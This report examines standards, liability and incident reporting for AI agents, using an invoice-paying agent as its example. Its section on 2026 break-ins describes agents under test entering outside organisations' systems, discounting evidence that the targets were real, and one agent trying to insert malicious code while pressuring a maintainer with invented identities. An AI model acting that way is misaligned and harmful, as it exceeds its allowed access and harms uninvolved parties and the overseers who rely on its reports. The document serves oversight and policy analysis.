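The right pass mark depends on how much harm a failure would do. A company whose agent pays 10,000 invoices a year, averaging €2,000 each, would misdirect about €20,000 a year if the agent failed on one invoice in 1,000. The company might reasonably accept that rate if its clerks make more mistakes, or if it usually gets the money back. The same rate would be far too high for an agent that sets drug doses.

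Before a standards body adopts any figure, several laboratories should test the same sealed versions of perhaps 20 agents, some good and some deliberately poor. Each laboratory would follow the same method but choose its own invoices. The laboratories should agree on which agents pass, except for those very close to the pass mark. If they don't, the method needs more work, because a certificate would depend partly on which laboratory the vendor hired.

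The standards body would then need to check how certified agents perform at work. If 30 companies each made 10,000 payments with agents certified at one failure in 1,000, auditors should find no more than about 300 wrong payments among the 300,000. If they found 900, the test would not be predicting performance at work, however well the laboratories agreed on its results. The auditors should also compare agents that narrowly passed with some that narrowly failed, perhaps by running the failed agents on the same invoices without access to the bank. If both groups made mistakes equally often, the pass mark would be excluding vendors without protecting buyers.

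## Who answers when an agent causes harm

An invoice agent certified at one wrong payment in 1,000 will still make some wrong payments. The buyer and the vendor can agree in advance who bears the loss, but an agent can also affect organisations that have made no such agreement. In the summer of 2026, agents under test entered the computer systems of organisations that had no contract with the testers and did not know about the test.

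### The break-ins of 2026

*Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), a commentary on the year's incidents, reports that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face came first, in July. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that OpenAI's incidents also compromised a range of institutions around the world.

Anthropic disclosed its four cases between 30 July and 9 September. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic judged this conduct misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it. So both the models and the people who set up the tests made mistakes.

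In August, Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

*AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed an incident of its own on 4 August. The institute had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes its finding that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off, took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented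 identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed because the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in the test, noticed and refused.

By 10 September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had also acknowledged that their agents had done more in these incidents than the companies first reported (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). An honest company may need weeks to work out what an agent did, but an affected organisation that relied on the first account could have stopped looking for damage too soon.

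### Who had to tell whom

Few laws clearly required these disclosures. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if somebody is in imminent danger. But a loss of control over a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury, which a break-in rarely does. In Europe, developers that signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days, but Meta refused to sign.

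Several other laws put the duty to report on the victim. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator, whoever broke in. The United States is preparing a comparable rule for critical infrastructure. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gives the deadlines as 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, but the rule was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once the rule takes effect, a power company would have to report an intrusion into its network, but a developer would not have to report that its agent was the intruder.

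The White House task force has told the leading AI companies to report incidents, but no statute backs that instruction. In December, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026) asked two House subcommittees for more leadership from Congress in responding to cyber incidents involving AI.

### Ten practices for the companies that run the tests

The federal government's main response to the break-ins was NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing test environments. The agencies say that deployers may also find it useful. The right-hand column of this table applies the ten practices to the invoice agent:

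| Stage | Practices | What the invoice agent's owner might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build the organisation's readiness to respond | Limit the agent to the mail, the purchasing database and the bank, and rehearse a wrong payment |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Set an alarm for payments to new accounts, and make sure the agent can't switch it off |
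| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Suspend the agent and keep the invoice, the agent's messages and the instruction to the bank |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Test the repair before the agent pays anyone again |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Tell the unpaid supplier, the relevant authority and other users of the same agent |

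Some of the advice on preparation applies to the summer's failures. Operators should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They should limit an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, route other traffic through a monitored gateway, and test their controls before relying on them. They may use AI systems in those tests only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. A developer following these rules would have been less likely to connect a hacking test to the internet by accident.

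The second practice includes a way for outsiders to report incidents, which would give someone like the software maintainer a place to complain. Organisations should also run drills, work with independent auditors and set criteria for rating an incident's severity. The agencies list a severity scoring system as future work, so for now two companies can rate the same break-in differently.

The practices on evidence and reporting matter most to people outside the company. But if a company's lawyers worry that disclosure could lead to a legal claim, it can follow the first seven practices and skip the three on reporting without breaking any federal rule.

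### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This applies even if the policy was unwritten and nobody outside was harmed. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

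"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The definition excludes the agent that reads hidden text in a fraudulent invoice and pays the thief, because the agencies treat the thief's text as an instruction. They explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. This distinction helps with repairs, because a company that has been attacked has to block the route the thief used, while after a control incident it has to find out why the agent acted on its own, and blocking one route may not be enough. A single event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company unprompted.

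Nelson's slides for NIST's May workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), help explain why the agencies needed a new term. Nelson notes that the working definition NIST shared with CISA covered AI as the victim or target of an incident. That definition does not cover an agent that attacks somebody else without orders.

The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, so the definition can cover the invoice agent. If the agent decides on its own to pay an account that nobody approved, that is a control incident. If the bank blocks the payment, it is probably a near-miss. A payment sent to the wrong account because the agent misread a digit is harder to classify. Nobody told the agent to pay that account, but it was trying to carry out its instructions, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether it had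 compromised a control.

In its announcement of the practices, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. Under that description, the payment to the thief would count, but an escape from a test environment that affected nobody might not. A buyer who compares two vendors' incident totals needs to know which definition each vendor used.

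### The workshop's findings and the victims' objection

NIST's report on the May workshop is broader in scope than the October practices. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents among the areas that need work, along with the unclear division of roles between developers, deployers and users.

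Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued in an abstract published by NIST (2026) that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans. He thinks every phase of the traditional plan, from preparation to the review afterwards, needs rethinking when an autonomous agent is involved. For example, an investigator can examine a hacked server for traces of the intruder, but an agent may behave differently when the investigator runs it again.

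Another set of slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to learn from one another. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated public body about a particular event. Neither practice guarantees that the victim will be told anything.

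Parnes's complaint that the October practices leave victims exposed is strongest here. An organisation that finds an intruder in its network usually can't tell whether the intruder is a criminal or somebody's test. A reporting channel at OpenAI is useless to a victim who doesn't know OpenAI's agent was responsible. Under the practices, the developer should coordinate with affected parties, but the victim has no right to the agent's logs or to compensation.

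The agencies could fairly answer that their guide is for the companies running the agents, and that compensation is a matter for courts and legislatures. But a victim who goes to court will need evidence held by the developer, and may not be able to prove what happened if the developer has deleted its logs.

### Contract, negligence and defective products

Responsibility could fall on the developer that built the model, the vendor that built an agent on it, the company that deployed the agent, or the person who gave it a task. Anthropic's four cases are fairly simple because the developer was also running the test. In the British case, Anthropic had built the models behind most of the misbehaving agents, but a government institute was running them. A victim could blame Anthropic for the models' behavior and the institute for letting them reach the internet.

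When the companies involved have a contract, it usually determines who bears the loss. Software vendors commonly cap their liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year. If a buyer pays €12,000 a year for an invoice agent that sends €60,000 to a stranger, the buyer would bear at least €48,000 of the loss under such a cap. The vendor's contract with the model's developer may contain a similar cap. The buyer's bank generally owes nothing if it carried out a valid instruction. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account, and a bank that fails to check must refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result. If the bank warns of a mismatch and the agent proceeds anyway, the buyer bears the loss.

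Outsiders such as Hugging Face have not agreed to any cap. They can sue for negligence, but must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. A developer's argument that nobody could foresee a break-in by an agent under test would be much weaker now than before July 2026.

A published standard would help a court decide what "reasonable care" meant, but following one is not always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, AI companies could not protect themselves just by agreeing on a weak standard.

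Under product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A model's developer could therefore be liable for harm caused by an agent that another company built.

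The directive also helps claimants with evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. That rule could well apply to an agent whose developer can't explain its behaviour.

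But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. The company that bought the invoice agent can't use it to recover a misdirected payment, and a job applicant can't use it if their only complaint is that a recruitment agent discriminated. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Europeans therefore still depend on contracts and national negligence law to recover ordinary commercial losses.

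### What courts and the trade regulator have done

Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, but earlier disputes over automated systems suggest how they might reason. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal considered a chatbot that had wrongly told an Air Canada passenger he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling came from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts, but a higher court seems unlikely to let a company deny responsibility for its software.

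*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is harder to apply to agents. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled them. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court examined what that side's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and it ruled that the exchange had no right to cancel. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the people who build an invoice agent may have no idea that it will accept an absurd price, so a court can learn much less from what they knew.

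In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells software that screens applications, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but it suggests that a vendor may share responsibility with the employer. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

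The Federal Trade Commission can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which could cover a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have. The probe could therefore make some of the companies' promises enforceable, but it could also encourage them to promise less. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, and its main purpose is to protect consumers, so an organisation whose network an agent has entered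 may gain little from the case.

### What a standard would add

Much of the uncertainty in these disputes is about facts that a standard could require companies to record, starting with what the agent did. In May 2026, security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance that, according to the law firm Reed Smith, recommends combining the logs of individual agents into one readable record for the whole system, including the agents' reasoning and tool use. For the invoice agent, a standard could require the time of each step, the model version, the source of the bank details, the name of anyone who approved the payment, and the instruction that reached the bank. The agent's written reasoning would be useful but less reliable, since a model's explanation may not match what caused its action. The company should store the log where the agent can't edit it.

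A standard could also require a named organisation to answer for each agent. Credentials can already tie an agent to its owner, but a stranger who finds the agent in their network needs a contact who will reply. The named organisation would have to stop the agent, preserve the evidence and deal with claims, and could then recover its costs from whoever was at fault. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) already separates the responsibilities of AI providers from those of their customers, but a victim should not have to work out that division before getting help.

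How soon a report is due depends on what it is for. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should tie each reporting duty to a public purpose. A warning to a victim is most valuable within hours, even if it is incomplete, while a regulator looking for patterns can wait longer for a better account. The corrections that OpenAI and Anthropic made in September suggest that a standard should require both an early notice and a fuller report later, with a duty to update the notice when the company learns more.

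A severity scale would then decide which deadline applies. The levels in this table are only an illustration:

| Level | Invoice agent | Agent under test | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | The bank blocks a payment to an unapproved account | The operator stops an attempted escape | Confidential report within 30 days |
| Contained | The agent pays the wrong account, but the company recovers the money | The agent leaves its test environment but enters no outside system | Regulator within 15 days |
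| Harm to outsiders | A supplier or customer loses money | The agent enters another organisation's system | Victim within 24 hours, regulator within 72 |
| Severe | Many companies lose money through the same fault | The agent disrupts an essential service | Victim and regulator immediately |

The scale would need precise boundaries. Without them, a company could grade every escape as contained until a victim proved otherwise.

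### How aviation learns from near-misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons. The FAA can't use the reports to punish people, unless they concern accidents or crimes, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Operators must separately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents immediately.

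Several features of this arrangement would suit invoice agents. Thousands of companies use similar software, so a company could report a blocked payment without revealing its identity, and others could check whether their agents had the same fault. Frontier developers are harder to protect because there are few of them. A report that a powerful new model had tried to leave its test environment would probably identify the company.

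Developers also have more to fear from lawsuits than a pilot who reports a mistake does. Congress barred the use of the safety board's accident reports in claims for damages because of a similar worry. Legislators could give near-miss reports about agents the same protection, since a near-miss has no victim who needs the evidence. They should be much more cautious about protecting records of actual harm, because Hugging Face or an unpaid supplier might have no other way to prove a claim.

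### Where the five views agree

People who disagree about who should write the standards still have good reasons to accept a common log and a named responsible party. Protocol engineers already want to trace each action to a person's approval. Insurers need the same record to investigate a claim, regulators need it to establish a breach, and a careful AI company can use it to show that somebody else was at fault.

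Reporting serious incidents also has wide support in principle. The planned Standards Authority would write rules for it, the federal agencies recommend it, and legislators in California and Europe already require it in some cases. All five would probably accept a shared severity scale, though the companies may prefer one that classes fewer incidents as serious.

They disagree more about who receives the report and how soon. An industry body might share it only with its members, while insurers would want it to set prices and legislators could demand its publication. They disagree most about who pays. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would give an organisation like Hugging Face a clearer claim, but developers would have to accept a cost they can now contest under negligence law.

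## How long standards take to mature

Companies, regulators and insurers could agree on a log and a severity scale for agents now, or wait until they know more about how agents fail. Those who prefer to wait fear that an early standard will preserve bad practice. Their opponents answer that companies are already giving agents access to bank accounts, and that a standard published in 2030 would come too late for many of them. Older industries give some idea of how long the work takes. The payment-card networks took about four years to go from their first security rules to fines, while the best-known standards for automated driving have not led to a penalty of their own after more than a decade.

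### The case for waiting

An early standard describes a technology that is about to change. *USB-C for AI Agents*, a post on a site for programmers, warns against standardising "the plumbing" before anyone understands what will flow through it. A standard for agents written in 2023, when most AI products only drafted text for a person to use, would probably have required a person to approve every action. Auditors might still be checking for those approvals today, even though a later experiment by Anthropic found that people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

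Critics also raise a commercial objection, which *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of international AI standards, sets out and answers. They say rigid rules slow down useful products, keep new companies out and strengthen incumbents. A large vendor can afford to rebuild its agent around an outdated requirement, but a start-up with a better design may not be able to.

Few people say that agents need no standards yet. Ajeya Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" a model's attempts to escape control, and Britain's science department thought it premature to accredit AI assurance firms, but both want the underlying work to continue. They object to certifying things that nobody can yet measure well, and that objection is hard to answer. A certificate based on a poor test could leave the buyer of an agent that pays invoices worse off than no certificate would, because the buyer might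 stop checking the payments.

### The case for starting now

Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance wants open standards for purchases by agents before the market grows much larger. Writing for the World Economic Forum, he cites analysts' estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion in transactions by 2030. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says that standards, certification and assurance "cannot be retrofitted" once companies' own practices have become entrenched. That claim is probably too strong, since the card networks imposed security rules on shops that had taken cards for decades. But the process was slow and expensive, and MCP's maintainers already have to keep an outdated registration method to support older systems.

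*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) addresses the same dispute in research on the inner workings of AI models. It proposes starting with open discussion and drafts that people expect to revise. Early attempts will be imperfect, but they show where researchers disagree and record their arguments. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), which collects lessons from an automotive engineering congress, similarly advises companies to join standards discussions before regulation matures.

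Both sides cite the history of computer networking. In the 1980s ISO developed a family of network protocols called OSI, and from 1990 the US government required federal agencies to buy products that supported it. The government dropped the requirement in 1995, when most networks already used TCP/IP, the protocols behind the internet. *USB-C for AI Agents* treats OSI as an example of agreeing on a standard too early. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* draws the opposite lesson, that open standards which engineers revise quickly can beat those produced by a slow, rigid process.

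The US Defense Department adopted TCP/IP as its standard in 1982, two years before ISO published the OSI reference model, so the standard that won was the earlier one. Engineers had been running TCP/IP on real networks and correcting it as they went. This history supports starting early with a standard people can use and change, but it gives little support for making that standard compulsory straight away.

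### Payment cards, aircraft software and automated cars

The table gives the main dates for five standards in three industries. A "real penalty" here means a fine, a lost approval or exclusion from the market.

| Standard | First text | First independent assessment | First real penalty | Main push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-card security | Visa's rules, applied from 2001 | By June 2004 | 2005 | Thefts of card data, and the networks' contracts |
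| DO-178, airborne software | January 1982 | From 1982, by aviation authorities | Failed projects after 1985 | Existing law on aircraft approval |
| SAE J3016, levels of driving automation | January 2014 | None, because it only defines terms | None | Engineers and regulators who needed shared terms |
| ISO 26262, car electronics | Draft in 2009, standard in 2011 | By 2012 | None of its own, apart from lost orders | Carmakers buying parts |
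| UL 4600, self-driving vehicles | Draft in March 2019 | Part of the 2020 edition | No known case | A fatal crash in 2018 |

Visa announced its security programme for merchants in 1999, and its rivals followed with their own, according to the payments company Worldpay. Merchants that accepted several card brands had to satisfy several sets of rules. Visa and MasterCard combined their programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004.

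The first well-known failure came quickly, at CardSystems, a company that processed card payments. An outside assessor certified it under Visa's programme in June 2004, and within months thieves broke in and exposed about 40 million accounts. In July 2005 Visa and American Express announced that they would stop letting CardSystems handle their cards. InsideARM's *Most Large Merchants Meeting Data Security* describes how five "normally fierce competitors" founded a joint council in 2006 to manage the standard. The council writes the rules, but Visa still enforces them on its own network, according to its *Security Standards*.

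Publishing the standard did not persuade many shops to follow it. *Merchants Can No Longer Ignore the PCI Data Security Standard* (Hirsch, 2007) reports Visa's estimate that only 22% of the largest merchants complied, even though Visa had fined banks $3.4 million in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006. Visa then set a deadline of 30 September 2007, after which it would fine a bank $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not shown compliance. Nearly two-thirds of these merchants had shown compliance by that date, according to Business Travel News' *Merchants Accept Data Rules Card Companies Insist on Payment Security Standards*. The threat of fines does not explain all of this increase, because Visa had also offered $20 million in rewards, and 72% of the largest merchants had already had a first audit and drawn up a plan to fix the problems it found.

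Visa could also be lenient. Schuman's *Visa Gave TJX Until 2009 to Get PCI Compliant* reports that Visa told the bank of the retailer TJX it would suspend fines until the end of 2008 if TJX kept working on its security. Meanwhile, thieves stole data on more than 45 million cards from TJX. Visa fined the bank $880,000 in the summer of 2007, and SC Media's *Visa fines TJX credit card processor* notes that banks usually pass such fines on to the retailer.

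Aircraft software had a regulator from the start. Manufacturers were putting more of an aircraft's functions into software, and no airliner could carry passengers until the authorities had approved it. RTCA, a non-profit that advises the US aviation regulator, set up a committee in 1980 and published the standard DO-178 in January 1982. Manufacturers wanted to know what would satisfy the authorities, and the legal need for approval gave them a reason to follow the standard even without an accident.

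Elliott (2011), a Boeing engineer, describes the first edition in the presentation *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* as a set of best practices with no specific objectives. It left unclear which documents a manufacturer had to show the authorities, and people soon agreed that it needed revising. The second edition, published in 1985, was far more rigorous, but entire projects failed because manufacturers and authorities interpreted it differently. The third, DO-178B, appeared in 1992 and sorted software into five levels according to how much harm its failure could do. It lasted until December 2011. Even with a regulator that could ground aircraft, the industry needed ten years and three editions to produce a lasting standard.

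Standards for automated driving began with vocabulary. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, is the latest revision of a document first issued in 2014. It defines six levels of automation, from none to a car that can drive itself anywhere. California wrote the levels into its rules for testing driverless cars, but J3016 itself sets no safety requirements.

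ISO 26262 sets requirements for faults in a car's electronics, and it spread because carmakers asked their suppliers to follow it. But it was written for ordinary cars, in which a driver can often take control when something fails. A driverless car can also do harm when every part works as designed, for example by mistaking a person for a shadow. An agent standard written on the assumption that a clerk was watching every payment would have a similar gap.

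UL 4600 is a safety standard for driverless vehicles. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces it to an event in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The first edition came out two years later. A UL vice-president called this "standardization keeping pace with emerging industries" in a press release from ULSE, the UL organisation that now publishes its standards. Although the standard did keep pace, following it is voluntary.

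Penalties for driverless cars came from regulators. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. A year later, the federal road safety regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. Officials could enforce the reporting rule without first agreeing on how safely a driverless car must drive.

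### Ten doublings in three years

If a committee takes three years to write a standard for agents, the agents may be very different by the time it finishes. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, METR's time horizon would double ten times in three years, a 1,024-fold increase. If agents could handle one-hour tasks when the committee first met, they would handle tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, when the standard came out.

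| Drafting period | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at seven months |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, from draft to first edition (13 months) | About 4 | About 2 |
| DO-178B (about three years) | About 10 | About 5 |
| DO-178C (nearly seven years) | About 23 | About 12 |

The right-hand column uses METR's average rate for 2019 to 2025, which gives a 35-fold increase, or about five doublings, in three years. Either rate could change. The measurement seems fairly sound, since even the largest change in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, under 10%, would leave about nine to eleven doublings in three years. Naam raises a more serious doubt, that the tasks agents complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predict. But even five doublings in three years would be a lot for a standards committee.

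Tests of maximum ability are the hardest to keep useful. Most of the tasks behind METR's first time horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges, so they can't distinguish between models that complete nearly all of them. Harder tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. An industry body that used a benchmark score to decide which models need review, as Demis Hassabis proposed, would regularly have to pay for new tasks like these.

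A pass mark for reliability goes out of date more slowly. A wrong payment of €2,000 costs the buyer the same whichever model made it, so the laboratory could keep a limit of one wrong payment in 1,000 as agents improve, though it would need new invoices and new attacks for the tests.

Rules on logs, authority and reporting depend even less on what the model can do. A company can record who approved a payment, require a named person to authorise a new account, and warn a victim within 24 hours, whether the agent works for ten minutes or ten weeks. PCI DSS offers some evidence for this, since it had 12 main requirements in 2006 and has 12 today, including one to log access to card data. But Triple DES, which Hirsch gave as an example of strong encryption in 2007, is now so outdated that NIST has not allowed federal agencies to encrypt new data with it since the end of 2023.

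Definitions can also become outdated. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe robotaxis in San Francisco that got in the way of emergency crews without hitting anyone. Some had stopped to avoid a possible crash, which looks safe if safety only means avoiding collisions. Koopman and Widen therefore propose new definitions for ISO 26262, UL 4600 and a related standard, ISO 21448. An agent log could become outdated in the same way if it had a field for "the person who approved the payment" and companies started to let another program approve payments.

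### Ways of keeping a standard current

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), standards writers can either revise their specific requirements as often as the technology changes or keep to phrases such as "best practices", which give auditors little to check. Standards bodies have tried several ways to avoid this choice.

One option is to publish frequent, clearly numbered versions. NIST puts the year in the number of its taxonomy of attacks on AI, and November's draft is the third edition in under three years, so the agency could cover agents without starting a new document. UL 4600 also reached its third edition within three years, when UL (2023) added self-driving trucks. With frequent revisions, a company must keep updating its safety case, the structured argument that its vehicle is safe. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that companies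 may use an older version for a reasonable transition period. For agents, that period would have to be short if the new version covered an attack that thieves were already using.

Another is to require a result and leave the method open. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* describes DO-178B, which stayed in force for 19 years, as a total rewrite that moved away from prescribed processes. Elliott thinks it did not move far enough, because some of its objectives in effect required a particular test method. DO-178B also did not address object-oriented programming, a way of building software from reusable parts. Engineers from NASA, Boeing and elsewhere started a handbook on the subject in 2000 but abandoned it in 2005. Formal guidance came only with DO-178C, in 2011.

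The card council tried something similar in 2006, when it let merchants who could not encrypt their data use other measures of equal strength. Hirsch reports that auditors disagreed about what was strong enough, and that merchants could look for a lenient auditor. A standard that leaves the method open therefore works best when the result is a number, such as how many planted bad payments a company stopped, which auditors can count even if they might disagree about what "equivalent protection" means.

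Expiry dates force companies to stop using old versions of a standard. Minor changes can happen quickly. PCI DSS 1.1 lapsed on 31 December 2008, three months after version 1.2 came out, according to *PCI DSS requirements*, an anonymous history of the standard. Replacing equipment takes longer. After researchers broke an old method of encrypting web traffic in 2014, the PCI council told merchants to stop relying on it by June 2016, then extended the deadline to June 2018, when it finally took effect. Aviation allows old versions for even longer. The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, issued in 2017, includes guidance for companies that want to use processes from DO-178B, a 1992 standard, on new software. That may be reasonable for aircraft that fly for 30 years, but few buyers would want an AI agent certified only against attacks known decades ago.

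Finally, a standards body can publish a technical specification before the full standard. ISO did this in January 2019 for cars that cause harm without any fault in their parts. Engineers could use the specification while the committee worked on the full standard, ISO 21448, which was published in June 2022. ISO allows such a specification to last at most six years, and it lapses if nobody has replaced it by then. Without a limit, a stopgap can last much longer. The aviation industry's guidance on electronic hardware, DO-254, dates from 2000, and the US regulator was still filling its gaps with a separate circular in 2022.

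NIST is trying to shorten the start of the process with its "Zero Drafts". The agency writes a preliminary text with public input and offers it to a formal standards body, which can then amend it instead of starting from scratch. This would also make it harder for a company to gain influence by writing the first draft.

### Dates ahead for agent standards

In a keynote at a 2026 American National Standards Institute summit, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards yet exist for agents. The slides show how far official guidance has lagged behind the products. NIST published its generative AI profile in July 2024, about 20 months after chatbots became popular. It launched the agent programme in February 2026, when companies had been using agents for a year or two. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's first deadlines, in March and April,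 which were for public comments, not finished standards.

In April, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gave the most specific forecast, that agent providers would face enforceable duties without finished harmonised standards from about mid-2026 to late 2027. The duties come from the AI Act and from the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, so the gap is narrower than forecast. But the main duties under both laws now begin within nine days of each other, and providers will face the same gap then if the standards are late again.

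| Date | Expected event |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | Comments close on NIST's taxonomy of attacks |
| 31 December 2026 | Signatories of the White House accord should have hired auditors and announced a timetable for controls |
| Late 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their Standards Authority |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply |
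| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements begin to apply |

No tested standard for agents is due by any of these dates, but the older industries suggest a rough range. If agents followed the card networks' timetable, counting from the launch of AIUC-1 in 2025, the first penalties would come in about 2029. If they followed aviation's, a lasting version would appear in the mid-2030s. The earlier date seems more plausible for agents that make payments, because banks and card networks already have contracts through which they could enforce a standard. Standards for agents that do open-ended work will probably take longer, since nobody has a good test for those agents yet.

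The publication of a standard will be a weak sign of maturity, as J3016 and the early years of PCI DSS show. Other events would be more convincing:

- A formal standards body publishes requirements for agents that an assessor can fail a product against.
- Several laboratories test the same sealed agents and agree on which ones pass.
- An accreditation body that sells neither certificates nor insurance approves some testers of agents and turns others down.
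- A bank, card network or regulator fines or excludes a company for breaking the standard, and the company is large enough to have resisted.
- The authors add a test because of a reported incident, and certified vendors have to pass it by a fixed date.

Fines could begin before laboratories agree with one another, as happened with payment cards. Visa was already penalising banks in 2005, but auditors still disagreed in 2007 about what the standard required.
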